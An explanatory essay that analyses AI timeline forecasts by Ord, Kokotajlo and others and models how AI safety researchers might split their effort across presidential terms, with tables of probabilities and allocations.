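Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027* and is a leading advocate of short timelines. Ord's essay includes Kokotajlo's forecast for when AI will match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates more than about 25 years away. Ord converts this forecast into a 28% chance for the current US presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later terms.

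Someone who hears only "2030" will probably imagine a range of two or three years. Ord thinks much of the apparent disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. One person says AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says it will more likely take ten or twenty. Both statements are true on Ord's own distribution.

Some of the disagreement is real, though. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about 1 in 5. They define the milestone differently, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

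Kokotajlo's forecasts aren't always broad either. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) predicted when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They assumed that companies would develop AI as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
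| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are about two years apart, but the dates in the last column span forty years. Someone deciding whether to start a ten-year project needs the last column more than the medians that people usually quote.

### A hundred people and four periods

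Suppose a hundred AI safety researchers each prepare for one of Ord's four periods, and their work is useful only if AI arrives in that period. As with the disease, the best split depends on how returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, the share of researchers preparing for each period should equal that period's probability. With square-root returns, the shares should be proportional to the squares of the probabilities. With constant returns, everyone should prepare for the most probable period.

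Many people think preparation matters more if AI arrives early, so the table also shows the best split if success in the current term is worth two or five times as much as success later. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Returns | Value of success in current term | Current term | Next term | Third term | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | same as later | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
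| Constant | double | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Square root | same as later | 28 | 44 | 6 | 21 |
| Square root | double | 61 | 24 | 3 | 11 |
| Square root | five times | 91 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | same as later | 28 | 35 | 13 | 24 |
| Logarithmic | double | 44 | 27 | 10 | 19 |
| Logarithmic | five times | 66 | 17 | 6 | 11 |

People who accept Kokotajlo's probabilities could therefore recommend assigning anywhere from nobody to everybody to the current term. If returns are constant, the whole field should switch from the next term to the current one once early success is worth more than 1.25 times as much as later success.

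The table also shows that a broad view achieves little by itself. If all hundred researchers accept Kokotajlo's probabilities and each prepares for the most likely period, they score 0.35 out of a possible 1, assuming square-root returns and equally important periods. Ord warns against this because it leaves nobody ready for AI to arrive early or late. A hundred specialists who are each certain of one period, in camps of 28, 35, 13 and 24, would score 0.520, and the best split would score 0.525.

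Presidential terms are also a fairly arbitrary way to divide the future. If we split the last period into four terms with a 6% chance each, the square-root rule gives them only 6 people in total, instead of 21. The logarithmic rule still gives them 24. Whether to split the period depends on whether the same preparations would work throughout it. A new research field might be useful in any of those later terms, which is a reason to keep them together.

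### Why most people might still work on short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Ord in the comments. He agreed with what he took to be the essay's thesis but thought most people should focus on short timelines anyway. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. In Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put it at a bit below 30% by the end of 2028, almost double his previous estimate.

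Most of his argument is about how much a person's work can achieve. He thinks early arrival is riskier, so there is more to gain from reducing the risk. The table's factors of two and five measure this kind of advantage.

He also thinks it is easier to aim work at the near future, because less will have changed by then. That makes each person more productive, which shifts the best split less than making success more valuable would. If people preparing for the current term get twice as much done, that term gets 44 people under the square-root rule, compared with 61 if success there is worth twice as much. Under the logarithmic rule it still gets 28, because doubling everyone's output adds the same amount however many people work on it.

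Work on early arrival is also more neglected, because people who join the field later can still help if AI arrives late. Suppose 20 more people will join in time to help with each of the three later periods. Under logarithmic returns and with the same probabilities, today's hundred should then split about 45/36/1/18 instead of 28/35/13/24, which leaves almost no one on the third period.

Greenblatt's remaining point may matter most. He expects work aimed at short timelines to be useful if AI takes longer, and thinks that work aimed at long timelines transfers less well in the other direction. To see the effect, we can combine the three later periods into one scenario with a 72% chance. Let x be the share of people preparing for the current term, and t the fraction of their work that is still useful if AI arrives later. Work on late arrival is useless if AI comes early. The effort available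 for late arrival is then 1 − x + tx, and under logarithmic returns the best share is:

x = 0.28 / (1 − t), up to a maximum of 1

The share of people who should do the early work is 28% if none of it transfers, 56% if half does, and 100% if at least 72% does. So Greenblatt's advice could be right even for someone who thinks that AI will probably arrive late and that early arrival deserves no extra weight.

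But t could also be negative. Another commenter objected that Anthropic and other companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify reaching the frontier, and then push it forward. If each person preparing for early arrival cancels half a person's work on late arrival, the best share falls to 19%. A third commenter didn't read Greenblatt's advice as addressed to employees of those companies, arguing that they have no power to make AI go well. Each kind of work therefore needs its own t, since the value for a safety technique may be very different from the value for a new AI company.

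### How much a slow project loses

Ord accepts that work on AI safety and governance is more neglected now than it will be later, and says this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He and Greenblatt disagree mostly about what slow projects can achieve.

Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to write it, publish it and let people read it. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A 20% loss rarely changes which project is best, because someone's best option is often several times better than their second best. For people whose best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, Ord guesses that it would remain their best option about half the time.

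Some slow projects also grow. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

These are successes that Ord remembers, and many organisations founded in 2009 must have come to nothing. His examples show that slow projects can have very large benefits, but not how often they do. The discount also depends heavily on whose probabilities we use. Kokotajlo's median in the essay was four years away, so by his estimate a book that takes five years to write would lose more than half its value.

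### Does the field already hedge?

Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival. He believes people who already work on making AI go well hedge strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it. But he isn't sure, because "it is hard to know the full portfolio of work".

Michael Dickens, another commenter, disagreed. He thinks the field puts too much of its effort into *alignment*, the problem of giving AI the right goals, and too little into slowing AI down. The sooner AI arrives, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment first.

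Dickens (2025) makes a related argument in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, which covers other problems that advanced AI may bring, such as the welfare of AI systems and the gradual loss of human influence. He observes that most research agendas on these problems are based on the assumption that the answer is more research. In his comment on Ord's essay, he said he had seen almost no research reports on how anyone would solve these problems if AI came soon. The best answer he knows of is to pause AI development.

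Ord and Dickens may be judging different things. Ord notices many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones, while Dickens asks whether the work would be finished in time. A researcher can be sure that AI will arrive in 2028 and still be working on a problem that will take until 2035. That researcher belongs to the short-timelines camp, but their project could only hedge against AI arriving late.

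Neither of them gives a count of people or money. A useful count would record when each project could produce results and what would be left of it if AI came sooner, because this can't be inferred from the researchers' beliefs alone.

How many researchers are already preparing for each period could matter more than further argument about the odds. Suppose 80 of the hundred researchers are preparing for the current term and only 5 for the last period. Under logarithmic returns, and with Kokotajlo's probabilities, one more person adds about 14 times as much expected value by preparing for the last period as by preparing for the current term. Even if early success is worth five times as much, the ratio is still nearly three. If the numbers are reversed, the next person should clearly prepare for early arrival.

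### Which number to state

Greenblatt says he usually reports probabilities close to what he believed before deferring to other people, to avoid what he calls "deference cascades". Deferring makes his range somewhat wider and his median later, but it also raises his probability of very early arrival.

In effect, he publishes something close to an independent impression and can use his considered view for his own decisions. He admits that the two are hard to separate because his opinions come partly from talking to many different people.

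One input to Kokotajlo's August forecast was how quickly AI's boost to programmers' productivity was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of around three and a half months, but Kokotajlo used five, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. A reader who averages all three forecasts will therefore count some of Lifland's and Greenblatt's judgement twice. A careful reader can allow for this because Kokotajlo disclosed it.

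### One report in November

Two weeks after Ord's essay, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027. Ord still gave a median of 2038 in July, though he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

Then in November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called this the biggest reason for changing their forecasts. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now think AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform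 top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

If we take 35–65% as the chance for the current presidential term and shrink the other periods' chances in proportion, the logarithmic rule assigns 35 to 65 people to the current term, and the square-root rule assigns 43 to 90. These figures are probably low, because the term lasts until January 2029.

In August, even Kokotajlo's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. That surprise fits Todd's finding that almost everyone expected AI to progress too slowly. A forecast can make this mistake even with a wide range, if it puts most of its probability too late. However, one surprise of this size doesn't prove that the model was overconfident.

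Many other people changed their minds at about the same time, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because so many of them were reacting to the same report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the changes are in the right direction, but that some people are now overreacting and others should have changed their minds months earlier. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

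*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives reasons for a smaller change in timelines. METR studied how much AI has sped up AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt a later step, from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in every field. METR's report has no evidence on that step, so these people may have little reason to change their timelines.

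Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings. In his earlier explainer, he showed that AI could account for most of the acceleration if it made each researcher seven times faster. He later worked out that a company in that position would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to use the latest AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of about 1.3 times. He also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration.

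If a field's members all follow the latest forecast, they may abandon slow projects that they can't easily restart. Forecasts can change twice in less time than it takes to complete a PhD. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. A year later, he and his colleagues gave at least a 35% chance that it would arrive before 2028.

Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it relies on AI arriving after 2027, and also bad if it has no fallback should AI take longer. In July Ord had proposed dividing that requirement among people, so that the community makes sure someone is working on each plausible period, while individuals can specialise in the one where they have the most to offer. A specialist doesn't have to think their period is the most likely. Someone who gives a ten-year project only a 35% chance of finishing in time should still choose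 it over one that is certain to finish, if it would do three times as much good.
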